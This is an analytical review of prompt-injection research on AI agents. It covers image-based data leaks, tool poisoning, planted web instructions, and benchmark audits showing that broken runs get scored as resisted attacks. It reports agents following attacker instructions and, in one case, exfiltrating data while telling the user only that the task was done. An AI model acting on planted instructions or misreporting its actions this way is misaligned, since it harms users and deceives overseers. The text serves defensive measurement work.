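There seems to be no published case in which a display quirk alone blocked an attack until a later interface change removed the quirk. The closest match involves what the model could read, and there the display created a risk instead of blocking an attack. Embrace The Red's *Google Colab AI* (2024) reports that in November 2023 the assistant in Colab, Google's tool for writing and running code in notebooks, could load outside images and so leak data. Google had instructed the model not to produce images, but that instruction proved easy to bypass.

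The author still considered the flaw minor because the assistant did not yet read the user's notebook, so an attacker would have had to persuade the user to paste malicious text into the chat. The missing feature was an accidental barrier at the first of the five conditions. The author expected Google to add the feature, which would make the flaw serious, and reported the problem immediately.

Google fixed the image leak and closed the report in January 2024. Later that year it began to include notebook content in the prompt, as the author had predicted, so instructions planted in a notebook could reach the model. The assistant no longer loaded the images, so the new feature did not create an automatic leak, although clickable links remained a risk. If Google had left the image flaw unfixed because it seemed minor, the new feature would have exposed users without any change to the display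 code.

Two other cases show why it's hard to establish that a barrier used to exist. Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio* recounts how, in August 2024, a researcher found that a Google product appeared to leak data through images again after an earlier fix. The researcher noted that the behaviour might have existed all along rather than being a regression. Nobody outside Google could tell without a test of the same technique on the earlier version. Google fixed the leak within 24 hours of a public message to one of its staff, by displaying the image code as text.

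The second case is Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor could draw diagrams from text the model had written, and Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* reports that these diagrams could load outside images. An editor without that feature would have shown the same output as text. The post does not describe a test of such a version, so it establishes that the diagram feature provided a path for an attack, but not that its absence had previously stopped one. Cursor released a fix in July 2025, but the fix was incomplete, according to CVELogic's *CVE-2025-61589*, an entry for a later vulnerability that affected versions up to 1.6.

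### Why failed attempts rarely become disclosures

Paul's server log is good evidence that Claude could leak data through its fetching tool in July 2026. But disclosures, like incident reports, cannot show how often a quirk protects users, because researchers have little reason to write about failed attempts. Paul mentioned the robots.txt failure only in passing, while describing an attack that succeeded. There would probably be no public record of that failure if Paul had given up after fifteen minutes.

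Vendors' rules reinforce this selection. Google told Checkmarx that its reward programme requires researchers to demonstrate vulnerabilities of "sufficient severity", and Microsoft invited further reports that "bypass existing safeguards". A researcher whose attack fails because a chat window doesn't load images has nothing to submit under either standard. The Colab report was an exception. Because of what Google might add later, its author reported a flaw that mattered little at the time, and Google paid nothing for it.

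Vendors could count some of these failures themselves, using records of the addresses their tools refused to open and the images their filters removed. These records would not include failures in plain-text interfaces, where the user sees a strange address on the screen and no component refuses or removes anything.

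## Experiments in which hijacked agents could not finish the attack

Researchers who run attacks themselves can count the failed attempts that disclosures leave out. In 2025 a group at Meta tested web agents on copies of two websites and recorded separately whether each agent started to follow the attacker and whether it finished. Many started but few finished, which the group attributed mostly to the agents' lack of skill. This is an accidental barrier because developers don't limit a model's skill to protect its users. In later experiments hijacked agents finished much more often, although some of the newest models are also harder to hijack.

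### WASP's two measures

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on working copies of GitLab, a code-sharing site, and Reddit, a discussion forum. The attacker was an ordinary user of the site, who could write an issue, a post or a comment but could not change the layout or other people's text. The researchers wrote 21 attacker goals, 12 for GitLab and 9 for Reddit, ranging from deleting a project to posting an insult, and checked that each was achievable on the site. The user's request was easy, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue. Pairing each goal with two user requests gave 42 scenarios, and presenting the attacker's instructions in two ways gave 84 trials for each setting.

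At the end of each trial, a program checked the site to determine whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal. For the hijack rate, GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the agent was pursuing that goal. The hijack rate is therefore less certain than the rate of completed attacks.

Each setting combined a model, a harness and sometimes a defence. One harness gave the model a text outline of each page, with or without a labelled screenshot. A second had Claude models operate a full desktop that they saw only as screenshots. A third delivered web pages as tool results. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o-mini and o1 to give tool results the lowest priority, a defence called instruction hierarchy. The counts below were calculated from the published rates, and the last column assumes that every completed attack also counted as a hijacking.

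| Model and what it saw | Defence | Hijacked, of 84 | Completed, of 84 | Completed as a share of hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, text outline | None | 29 (35%) | 2 (2%) | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, text outline | Warning in prompt | 28 (33%) | 2 (2%) | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool results | Instruction hierarchy | 45 (54%) | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o, text outline | None | 27 (32%) | 1 (1%) | 4% |
| GPT-4o, text outline | Warning in prompt | 14 (17%) | 0 | 0% |
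| GPT-4o, outline and screenshot | None | 36 (43%) | 3 (4%) | 8% |
| GPT-4o, outline and screenshot | Warning in prompt | 19 (23%) | 1 (1%) | 5% |
| o1, tool results | Hierarchy, harness guidance in system message | 72 (86%) | 14 (17%) | 19% |
| o1, tool results | Hierarchy, harness guidance in developer message | 49 (58%) | 13 (15%) | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, screenshots | None | 49 (58%) | 5 (6%) | 10% |
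| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, screenshots | Warning in prompt | 43 (51%) | 2 (2%) | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, screenshots | None | 45 (54%) | 3 (4%) | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, screenshots | Warning in prompt | 42 (50%) | 3 (4%) | 7% |

The third row shows how the completion rate alone can make a defence look better than it is. GPT-4o-mini with instruction hierarchy started to follow the attacker in more than half of the trials, but completed no attacks. It also completed only 30 per cent of the users' easy requests, compared with 75 per cent in the harness without the defence. The agent's poor performance on tasks in general probably explains much of its failure to complete attacks.

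### Where the agents went wrong

To find out why so few attacks succeeded, Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for one user request and all 21 attacker goals. In nearly half of these runs, the agent's first action after reading the planted text served the attacker. In some runs it then returned to the user's task, but often it took irrelevant actions while its reasoning showed that it was still pursuing the attacker's goal. They concluded that the main bottleneck was the agent's ability, not the strength of the attack, and called this "security through incompetence" ("security by incompetence" in the *WASP* abstract on the website of the ICML machine-learning conference).

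The phrase describes the irrelevant actions better than it describes the returns to the user's task. An agent that returns to the user's task may have lost track of the attack, or its training to put the user first may have taken effect only after a delay.

The harness may also have caused some of the agents' apparent incompetence. In one published trace, GPT-4o opened the account settings page, as the attacker wanted, but changed nothing there. It then looked for the issue the user had asked it to comment on, but could not find it because it no longer had the issue's address. This harness kept no record of earlier steps and showed the model only the current page, that page's address and the user's request. Developers have good reasons to give agents a memory, which could remove this obstacle without any change to the model.

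The screenshots may have created another accidental barrier. In half of the trials the attacker's instructions were in the text of the page, and in the other half a web address carried part of them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 started to follow the attacker in 34 of the 42 trials with the address but completed none of those attacks. With page text, it started in 11 trials and completed 3. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that a screenshot may not show the whole address, so Claude could have missed the attacker's goal. If they are right, these attacks did not fully meet the first of the five conditions, that the text reaches the model. But o1, which read pages as text, showed a similar pattern. It completed 4 of the 41 attacks it started to follow with the address and 10 of 31 with page text, so something besides the screenshots probably contributed.

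### What a more skilful agent would change

The five conditions described earlier reduce to three factors that experiments like WASP can estimate:

P(success) = P(exposed) × P(hijacked | exposed) × P(finished | exposed and hijacked)

The vertical bar means "given that", and an agent is exposed once it encounters the attacker's text. According to *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of attacks on teams of web agents, a low attack success rate is evidence of robustness only when exposure is high.

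WASP directed its agents to the page with the planted text, so exposure was close to 1 for o1. In its worse setting, o1 started to follow the attacker in about 72 of 84 trials and finished in 14, so it finished 14/72, or about 19 per cent, of the attacks it started:

0.857 × 0.194 ≈ 0.167

In the same trials, o1 completed about 70 per cent of the users' easy requests. Suppose it had finished hijacked tasks at that rate and the hijack rate had stayed the same:

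0.857 × 0.70 ≈ 0.60

The attacker would then have succeeded in about 50 of the 84 trials instead of 14. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because most of the attackers' goals took more steps than the users' requests. On ordinary GitLab and Reddit tasks, which are also harder than those requests, o1 succeeded only 21 per cent of the time. It finished similar shares of the hijacked tasks, 19 and 27 per cent, which supports the claim that skill was the limiting factor.

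By the same formula, if o1's finishing rate rose to 70 per cent, developers would have to cut its hijack rate from 86 to 24 per cent to keep completed attacks at 14 of 84.

However, the factors don't always change independently. Moving the harness's guidance for o1 from the system message to the developer message reduced hijacked trials from 72 to 49, but completed attacks fell only from 14 to 13. With so few completions, that difference could easily be chance. Still, the change seems mostly to have prevented hijackings that would have failed anyway. A developer who tracked only the hijack rate would have reported an improvement of about a third, even though attackers succeeded almost as often as before.

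### Why tool-poisoning attacks failed

Agents that call tools directly don't have to find the right button, but they can still misdirect an attack. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied tool poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions in a tool's description. The harness loads these descriptions into the prompt when it connects to a server through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to agents. The attacker wants the agent to misuse a different, legitimate tool, so the poisoned one never has to run.

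The researchers report 1,348 test cases on 45 real servers, although their breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497. They ran the cases on 20 model settings, and on average the attacks succeeded in 36.5 per cent of valid outputs. They sorted the failures into three kinds.

| Failure | What the agent did | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Did what the user asked, with no visible effect from the planted text | The most common failure |
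| Direct execution | Tried to call the poisoned tool itself | 18.9% of failures |
| Refused | Identified the instructions as suspicious and declined | Under 3% of valid outputs, even for the model that refused most |

Direct execution resembles WASP's unfinished attacks because the planted text influenced the agent, but the agent called the wrong tool. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure because the attack is no longer stealthy, but they also call it highly risky because the agent tried to run a tool that the attacker controls. If the 18.9 per cent held across all 20 settings, direct execution would account for about 12 per cent of valid outputs. The descriptions would then have influenced nearly half of valid outputs, and the attack would have succeeded in about three-quarters of those influenced. This completion rate is far higher than WASP's, probably because the agent only had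 to write one suitable tool call.

The "ignored" category is harder to interpret. It includes any model that recognised the instructions as irrelevant and carried on without saying so, or that never connected them with the user's request. In the first case the model's training may have worked as intended, while in the second the model was too weak to be misled. Refusals were rare, and they are the only failed attacks that clearly show a control working.

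MCPTox also covers less of the attack than WASP does. It records models' tool calls but doesn't check whether they achieved anything, so a "success" meets the third of the five conditions but not necessarily the fourth or fifth. It also excludes invalid outputs from the calculation. This makes sense for judging a properly working model, but it hides any protection that comes from a model's inability to write a usable call.

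### Hijacked agents now finish more often

The models in WASP's table date from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores are out of date. Later experiments used different tasks and attacks, so comparing their rates with WASP's wouldn't show a trend, but several also distinguish between starting an attack and finishing it.

Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, tested agents that operate a whole computer, with copies of a forum, a file-sharing site and a chat service. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs. By that measure GPT-4o attempted 92 per cent of the attacks and completed 66 per cent. The gap between attempts and completions was widest when the attacker wanted the agent to steal files. No agent completed such a theft on the forum or the file-sharing site, although GPT-4o attempted 88 per cent of them on the forum and 73 per cent on the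 file-sharing site. On the chat service it attempted every theft and completed 30 per cent. The researchers note that sending data is easier in a messaging tool than on the other two sites. The failures on those sites therefore seem to have depended partly on how awkward the sites were for an agent to use.

In those tests the agent started on the page with the planted text. The researchers then reran 50 tasks from the beginning, so the agent had to find the page itself, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attack success rate fell from 100 to 50 per cent. They chose the tasks on which attacks had succeeded most often, so the rates are higher than a typical sample would give. They inspected each run, recorded why attacks failed, and later added newer models. The table gives the results for four of the Claude models.

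| Model | Never reached the page | Ignored the text | Detected the attack | Tried but failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 25 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 24 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 38 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 of 50 |

Sonnet 3.7 finished 25 of its 32 attempted attacks, Opus 4.5 finished 38 of 39, and Opus 4.6 finished all 25. Failures to reach the page also disappeared. These two accidental barriers stopped 22 attacks on Sonnet 3.7 but only 3 on Opus 4.5, and the attack success rate rose to 83 per cent. It fell to 50 per cent with Opus 4.6 because that model explicitly identified half of the attacks in its reasoning. Sonnet 3.7 had the same rate, but for almost entirely different reasons. Anthropic has reason to maintain the detection that protected Opus 4.6, but it wanted to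 remove the navigation errors that protected Sonnet 3.7.

Other studies also found that hijacked agents often finished the attack. *VPI-Bench* (2025) planted instructions in what agents saw on screen. On an Amazon-like site, Claude Sonnet 3.7 attempted 48 per cent of the attacks and completed 32 per cent, while Sonnet 3.5 attempted 6 per cent and completed 4 per cent. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put WASP's goals behind a simplified interface, so that an agent would not count as safe merely because it could not operate the site. One of WASP's original attacks diverted DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus in 92 per cent of long GitLab tasks and succeeded in 58 per cent.

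WASP has become less informative in its original form. *ceLLMate* (2025) replicated its low completion rates, with under 17 per cent for o1 and under 7 per cent for the other models. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the original attacks no longer succeeded against recent models, and that a strengthened version succeeded in 17 per cent of trials against Claude Sonnet 4. *Prismata* (2026), which tests a defence for web agents, reports that one of WASP's plain attacks succeeded only once even without the defence. It separately counts how often the defence itself neutralised an attack, because agents sometimes ignore planted text on their own.

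A low success rate for old, fixed attacks is little evidence that an agent will resist an attacker who adapts. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected planted instructions from real websites and tried them on seven agents. The instructions succeeded on 0.5 to 4 per cent of tasks when left unchanged, and on 31 to 95 per cent when an automated attacker could revise them over up to 64 attempts.

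The same experiment suggests that lack of skill no longer explains every attack that stops late. Some of the goals required only a misleading answer, while others required the agent to change something, such as a file or a message. GPT-5.5 carried out 81 per cent of the first kind but only 29 per cent of the second, and Claude Sonnet 5 carried out 41 and 8 per cent. Both models were probably more cautious about actions than about answers. The changes were unlikely to be too difficult for them, since two older models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2, each carried out at least 90 per cent of the state-changing goals.

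*Conartist* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5.4, where 298 of 401 attacks that reached the agent did not produce the attacker's intended action. The study suggests that the agent could be diverted from its task but was likely to block steps such as gaining unauthorised access or handling sensitive data.

### Whether capable models are easier to exploit

Evtimov and colleagues warned that more capable agents might be more vulnerable unless defences improved too. Wang and colleagues reported that more capable models were often more susceptible, because tool poisoning exploits their skill at following instructions. Their best evidence comes from Qwen3, a family of models whose users can turn step-by-step reasoning on or off. Turning it on raised the attack success rate at all four sizes they tested, for example from 14 to 42 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model.

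The evidence about size is weaker. With reasoning on, the rate did not rise steadily with size. It was 42 per cent at 8 billion parameters, 27 per cent at 14 billion, 59 per cent at 32 billion and 51 per cent at 235 billion. The claim also does not hold consistently across companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 34 per cent, while GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI designed to be cheap, had a rate of 62 per cent.

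*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a newer study in which coding agents control a robot arm, also compares results within one model. Attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded 72 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort and 94 per cent at high effort, and the model never refused. But these totals include attacks in which users openly asked for something harmful. For indirect prompt injection alone, success stayed between 82 and 91 per cent in all five settings tested, so greater effort made much less difference.

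The largest test found no clear link between a model's capability and how often attacks on it succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

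The researchers compared these rates with each model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly less vulnerable, but the correlation (−0.31) was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). With about 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly −0.7 to +0.3, so the result is evidence against a strong tendency for more capable models to be more vulnerable, but does not rule out a weak one.

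Differences between developers were clearer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 per cent on the science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Within the Claude family, the most capable model was the most robust, with attack success rates of 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.5, 1.0 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 per cent for Haiku 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* also found wide differences among six leading models, with attacks succeeding 13 per cent of the time against GPT-5 and 43 per cent against DeepSeek-R1.

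The results of the competition and WASP conflict less than they seem to, because the competition made attacks easy to finish. Attackers could see the conversation and knew which tool call they needed, and the harmful action was similar to what the agent was already doing. The agent then had a single turn to act. The competition's results therefore mostly measure whether a model follows planted instructions and provide little evidence about whether it could complete a long attack.

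For an attack to count as successful, the agent's final message usually also had to hide what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and met the concealment requirement in about 53 per cent of those cases, so its published success rate was about 8.5 per cent. Nearly half of its harmful actions counted as failed attacks. The competition's rates are useful for comparing models, but they understate how often agents did something harmful.

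Capability and training seem to affect different factors in the formula. A more skilful agent is more likely to finish an attack it has started, while training can make it less likely to start one. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models in the same harness and measured how often each one clicked on a planted button or link. GPT-4o clicked in 75 per cent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 69 per cent, but the newer GPT-6.1 Sol clicked in only 4 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in only 2 per cent.

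The two newer models were able to carry out the attacker's goals. When Huang and colleagues added the malicious instructions to the user's own message instead of the web page, about a third of the attacks succeeded against each model. The low success rates of the web page attacks therefore came mainly from the models resisting the instructions. If an attacker found a way around that resistance, a lack of skill would offer little further protection.

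## Audits of benchmarks that count malfunction as resistance

The success rates in these experiments come from software that scores each attack. If the software can record only success or failure, a run that breaks down for an unrelated reason counts as a failed attack, and the agent looks more secure than it is. Audits published in 2025 and 2026 found this error in benchmarks of AI agents, along with errors that made agents look less secure than they were.

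### How a broken run scores as a secure one

In some runs the attack never reaches the model. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports this problem in Agent Security Bench (ASB), a popular set of 400 attack tests. ASB's software starts each request with two system messages, a format that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B do not accept. The researchers had a corrected version of the software but mistakenly launched four runs without it. The models' message templates rejected every request before the models could read it, and ASB reported an attack success rate of 0 per cent for each run.

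Partial breakdowns are harder to notice than a rate of exactly zero, which might make a researcher suspicious. The same study tested the model Mistral-Nemo-12B with a defence that uses special characters, called delimiters, to mark off part of the prompt. ASB reported an attack success rate of 30.5 per cent without the defence and 30.0 per cent with it, so the defence seemed to make no difference. But ASB had counted requests that ended in errors as failed attacks. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the rate was 30.3 per cent without the defence and 35.6 per cent with it, so the errors had hidden a sign that the defence made the agent easier to attack.

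An output that the harness cannot parse also counts as a failed attack, because no tool runs. A run that stops early can count as one too. *Heads of Security* (2026) ended any run that exceeded 12,288 tokens and counted both the user's task and the attacker's task as failures. It excluded tasks that could exceed the limit on the undefended model, but a defence that makes a model write more could still use up the tokens and appear to have stopped the attack. The main sign of this would be a fall in the number of user tasks completed.

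### Shaw's audit

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited an indirect prompt injection benchmark that it does not name. The benchmark's agents could read and send email, read and write files, and query a database. Each of its 43 attacks was meant to appear in material the agent would read.

Most of those attacks never appeared, because the software planted an attack only if the description of its location exactly matched one of four phrases. For 39 of the 43 attacks it did not match, and the software skipped them without an error message. It still ran those trials and counted them as attacks. They all used the same default emails and files, which contained one crude attack text, so the published results mostly came from dozens of repetitions of that text.

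The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, regardless of what the agent did with it. Users' tasks often required the same tool, so an agent that ignored the attack and ran the database query its user asked for could count as compromised.

To measure this error, Shaw built a corrected harness, recorded 258 attack runs and scored each recording in two ways. Scoring by tool name alone counted 56 runs (21.7 per cent) as successful attacks. Checking the arguments as well, such as the address an email went to, reduced the count to 3 (1.2 per cent), a difference due entirely to the scoring rule.

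A third error concerned harmless tasks. All the trials shared a handful of emails and files and one database table, so some tasks required files that did not exist. When the agent failed to find them, the benchmark recorded that the defence had wrongly blocked a legitimate request. It reported many such blocks even when no defence was running. In Shaw's own recordings of harmless tasks, separating these failures from real blocks lowered the rate of wrongful blocking from 10.3 to 6.7 per cent.

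The benchmark saved only overall percentages, not the tool calls, their arguments or the agents' final answers, so nobody could have found these errors from its results. Shaw found them by comparing the source code with the test data.

Shaw then gave four models ten trivial tasks, unrelated to security, to check whether they could use tools at all. GPT-5.6 Terra, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B produced valid tool calls in all ten. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B produced none and wrote ordinary text instead. Such a model would complete almost no attacks on any benchmark that requires tool calls, so Shaw reported Qwen2.5-Coder's security as unmeasurable.

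The result for Gemma corrected the opposite mistake. Gemma had failed every harmless task, and an earlier report had concluded from this that it could not use tools. Shaw attributes those failures to the missing files and other resources.

### Errors that made agents look less secure

The largest correction was in favour of Llama 3.1 8B. The audited benchmark had reported that 62.8 per cent of attacks on it succeeded, but none of the 43 in Shaw's harness did. Unlike Qwen's failure to attack anyone, this result came from a model that could act. Llama opened the material containing the attack in 41 of the 43 trials and completed the user's part of the task in 72 per cent of them, but never followed the attacker's instructions.

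The two figures come from different trials. The old benchmark mostly used one crude text and scored by tool name, while the new harness used subtler attacks and checked the arguments of tool calls. Llama might have obeyed the crude text in some of the original trials, but no records survive to check this. Even for the new attacks, 0 successes in 43 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8 per cent.

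ASB's scoring had errors in this direction too. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that the benchmark added the attacker's tools to the agent's shortlist for each step, even when the agent had not chosen them, and counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When the researchers let GPT-4o choose freely from the full set, which still included the attacker's tools, the success rate fell from about 70 per cent to 9.25 per cent.

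ASB also counts an attack as successful if the agent calls the harmful tool and refuses in the same run. According to *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), between 5 and 28 per cent of ASB's recorded successes include a refusal. Counting these runs can be correct, because a refusal does not undo the damage if the tool call itself caused it. The study therefore reports both the original rate and a stricter one that counts only runs without a refusal.

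Shaw's audit has one author, and outsiders cannot check it because they cannot identify the benchmark it describes. The effective sample is also smaller than 258, since the 258 runs are six times 43 and the paper reports results for six combinations of model and defence. All three successes involved GPT-5.6 Terra, one in each of three combinations, and they probably came from the same attack. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) warns against treating repeated measurements as independent trials. The 1.2 per cent figure is therefore good evidence about the scoring rule but poor evidence about how often attacks succeed in general.

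The attacks were also fixed in advance rather than adaptive. Shaw therefore claims only that a valid test does not reproduce Llama's reported vulnerability, not that the model is safe. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, using a different method, also found independently that scoring can inflate attack success.

### Valid and invalid outputs in InjecAgent

Researchers had recognised the problem of malfunctions by 2024. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) built *INJECAGENT*, an early benchmark for agents that use tools. They tested 30 agents on 1,054 cases, each pairing one of 17 user requests with one of 62 attacker instructions.

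They used GPT-4 to draft the attacker instructions and found that about 30 per cent lacked details that a tool required. An agent trying to obey such an instruction would have had to ask for the missing details, and the benchmark would have scored the attack as a failure. The researchers completed these instructions by hand because such a failure "does not reflect the agents' resilience to attacks".

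They also set aside outputs that they could not classify as either a success or a failure. An output was invalid if it departed from the required format, pointlessly repeated the user's tool call, or contained nothing of substance. This gave three measures:

- valid rate = valid outputs ÷ all outputs
- ASR-valid = successful attacks ÷ valid outputs
- ASR-all = successful attacks ÷ all outputs

ASR stands for attack success rate. ASR-all equals the valid rate multiplied by ASR-valid, so an agent can get a low ASR-all either by resisting attacks or by producing unusable output. The table gives results for four of the agents in the benchmark's basic setting.

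| Model | Valid rate, no attack | Valid rate, under attack | ASR-valid | ASR-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 98.8% | 23.6% | 23.3% |
| Llama2-70B | 82.4% | 45.1% | 86.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen-7B | 82.4% | 24.1% | 87.4% | 21.1% |
| Llama2-13B | 100.0% | 1.7% | 50.0% | 0.9% |

When Qwen-7B produced a valid output, it followed the attacker 87 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-4. Yet its ASR-all is slightly lower than GPT-4's, which makes it look more secure. Zhan and colleagues found that models rated higher for general ability tended to produce valid outputs more often, which supports their view that invalid outputs reflect a lack of capability.

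Llama2-13B is a more extreme case. Its outputs were all valid when the tool results were harmless, but only about 18 of 1,054 were valid under attack, and 9 of those carried out the attack. If every invalid output had instead been a resisted attack, its success rate would have been 1 per cent. If every one had been a success, the rate would have been 99 per cent. The general formula for this range, with s successes and u unusable runs out of n, is:

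s/n ≤ attack success rate ≤ (s + u)/n

ASR-all is the right measure of how often an agent did harm as tested. ASR-valid is a better guide to what might happen if an update fixed the garbling, but using it this way means assuming that the newly usable outputs would resemble those that were already valid. With only 18 valid outputs, that assumption is weak. A report needs to give both rates and the number of invalid outputs.

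Evtimov and colleagues left one agent out of WASP because its malfunctions could have been mistaken for resistance to attacks. The agent ran OpenAI's o1 in a harness that gives the model a text outline of each page, and it performed badly even on ordinary tasks. The researchers read its traces (records of each step in a run) and found that o1 was not writing its actions in the format the harness needed. Attacks often hijacked o1 in a different harness, so a low attack success rate in this one would have reflected a formatting mismatch that a developer could fix by changing the parser. They caught the mismatch because they had measured ordinary performance and then examined the runs.

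### What a report needs before a failed attack counts as defence

A report needs proof that the attack text reached the model. In Shaw's harness, each test names the file, email or database column that will contain the attack, and the run aborts if that location does not exist. The harness also rejects a test if the user's task would never lead the agent to read that location. The agent may still not open the file, so the report should also give the number of trials in which it did (41 of 43 for Llama).

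An audit also has to check that the agent can use its tools on harmless tasks, in the same harness and with the same defence running. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a detector of planted instructions on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks to which they had added attacks. With the detector, no attack on GPT-4o succeeded, but the agent completed only 7 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 52 per cent. The detector was a deliberate defence, but much of its apparent success may have come from disabling the agent.

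A model can pass a check on harmless tasks and still break down under attack, as Llama2-13B did. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) therefore also reports the attack success rate among runs in which the agent completed the user's task. This excludes runs in which the agent broke down, but it also excludes attacks that succeeded by preventing the user's task, so it can only supplement the overall rate.

Some user tasks in AgentDojo, another popular benchmark, were impossible to complete under attack because the planted instructions replaced information the agent needed, such as the amount of a bill. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected the placement of the instructions and some overly strict scoring, GPT-4o's completion rate for user tasks under attack rose from 61 to 72 per cent.

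Benchmarks should judge an attack's success by what the agent did to the outside world. The scoring software can check the arguments of the calls that ran, as Shaw's does, or the final state of the website, as in WASP. The agent's account is less reliable. In the one attack that succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra with no defence in place, the agent sent out the data and told the user only that the requested task was complete.

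Finally, researchers should store a trace of every run, detailed enough to show why the attack failed. *PACE* (2026) records a refusal by the model, a broken tool, a block by the defence and an ordinary task failure as separate outcomes, so a broken tool never counts as a success for the defence.

Researchers also need to state how they count runs in which the defence breaks. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), which tests monitors that block or allow an agent's actions, counts a monitor that crashes as having allowed the action. As a check, it also excludes 20 tool calls, out of 1,314, for which a monitor crashed or gave no clear verdict.

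With stored traces, others can correct a scoring error without rerunning the agent, as Shaw did for the tool-name rule. But if an attack never reached the model, the trace can't show how the model would have responded, so Shaw had to rerun those 39 attacks.

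## Whether barriers survive new models and new agent software

An audit can show why an attack failed on the day of the test, but not whether the attack will still fail after an update to the model, the harness or both. Some accidental barriers depend on how well the model and harness fit together, so a change to either one can remove them.

### Output habits that change between versions

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, they gave each version 50 easy problems from the programming site LeetCode, asked for code only, and submitted the answers unedited to the site's automatic judge. The judge accepted 52 per cent of the answers from the March version of GPT-4 and 10 per cent of those from the June version.

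Formatting explains much of the fall. The June version wrapped its code in marks that make a chat window display text as code. Those marks are not valid Python, so a program that includes them does not run. Chen and colleagues also scored the answers after removing everything that was not code.

| Version | Accepted as written | Accepted after removing extra text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
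| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

The last column shows that the June version wrote more correct programs than the March version on these 50 problems, which supports the study's critics. An early version of the study reported only whether the code ran as written, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* replied that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. The post distinguishes a model's capabilities, which come from months of expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which developers regularly adjust with cheaper fine-tuning. It found evidence that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but none that it had lost capability.

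These were ordinary programming tasks, but an attack that needed the model's code to run would have met the same obstacle. In a harness that executed GPT-4's answers unedited, the June update would have stopped many such attacks at the third of the five conditions, a valid tool call. The protection would have lasted until a developer added a step to remove the marks, which would probably have happened quickly because the marks broke legitimate work too. More of the model's code would then have worked than before the update.

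The same update had the opposite effect in another harness. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 in an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia, built with LangChain, a popular software framework. The agent gave exactly the right answer to 1.2 per cent of questions in March and 37.8 per cent in June. In one March example, GPT-4 found the answer but wrote it in a format LangChain could not parse, so the user received an error message. A security test of the March agent might have recorded very few successful attacks for the same reason. GPT-3.5's score in this harness fell by almost nine percentage points over the same period, so two models from the same company changed in opposite directions.

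Random variation does not explain changes this large. Chen and colleagues gave the same opinion survey twice to each of two versions of GPT-3.5. Answers differed between runs by 2.8 per cent for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version, but 27 per cent differed between the two versions.

### Why nobody may notice the change

A developer may not know that the model has changed, because the provider can update the model behind a name without changing the name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the tests. Dated versions, called snapshots, give developers more control, but AI as Normal Technology notes that in 2023 OpenAI kept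 them available for only a few months.

A developer named Misra told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that people come to trust a certain behaviour, and then "the behavior changes without you knowing". Willison (2023), in *20th July 2023*, doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker, but thought the lack of release notes might be the more important story.

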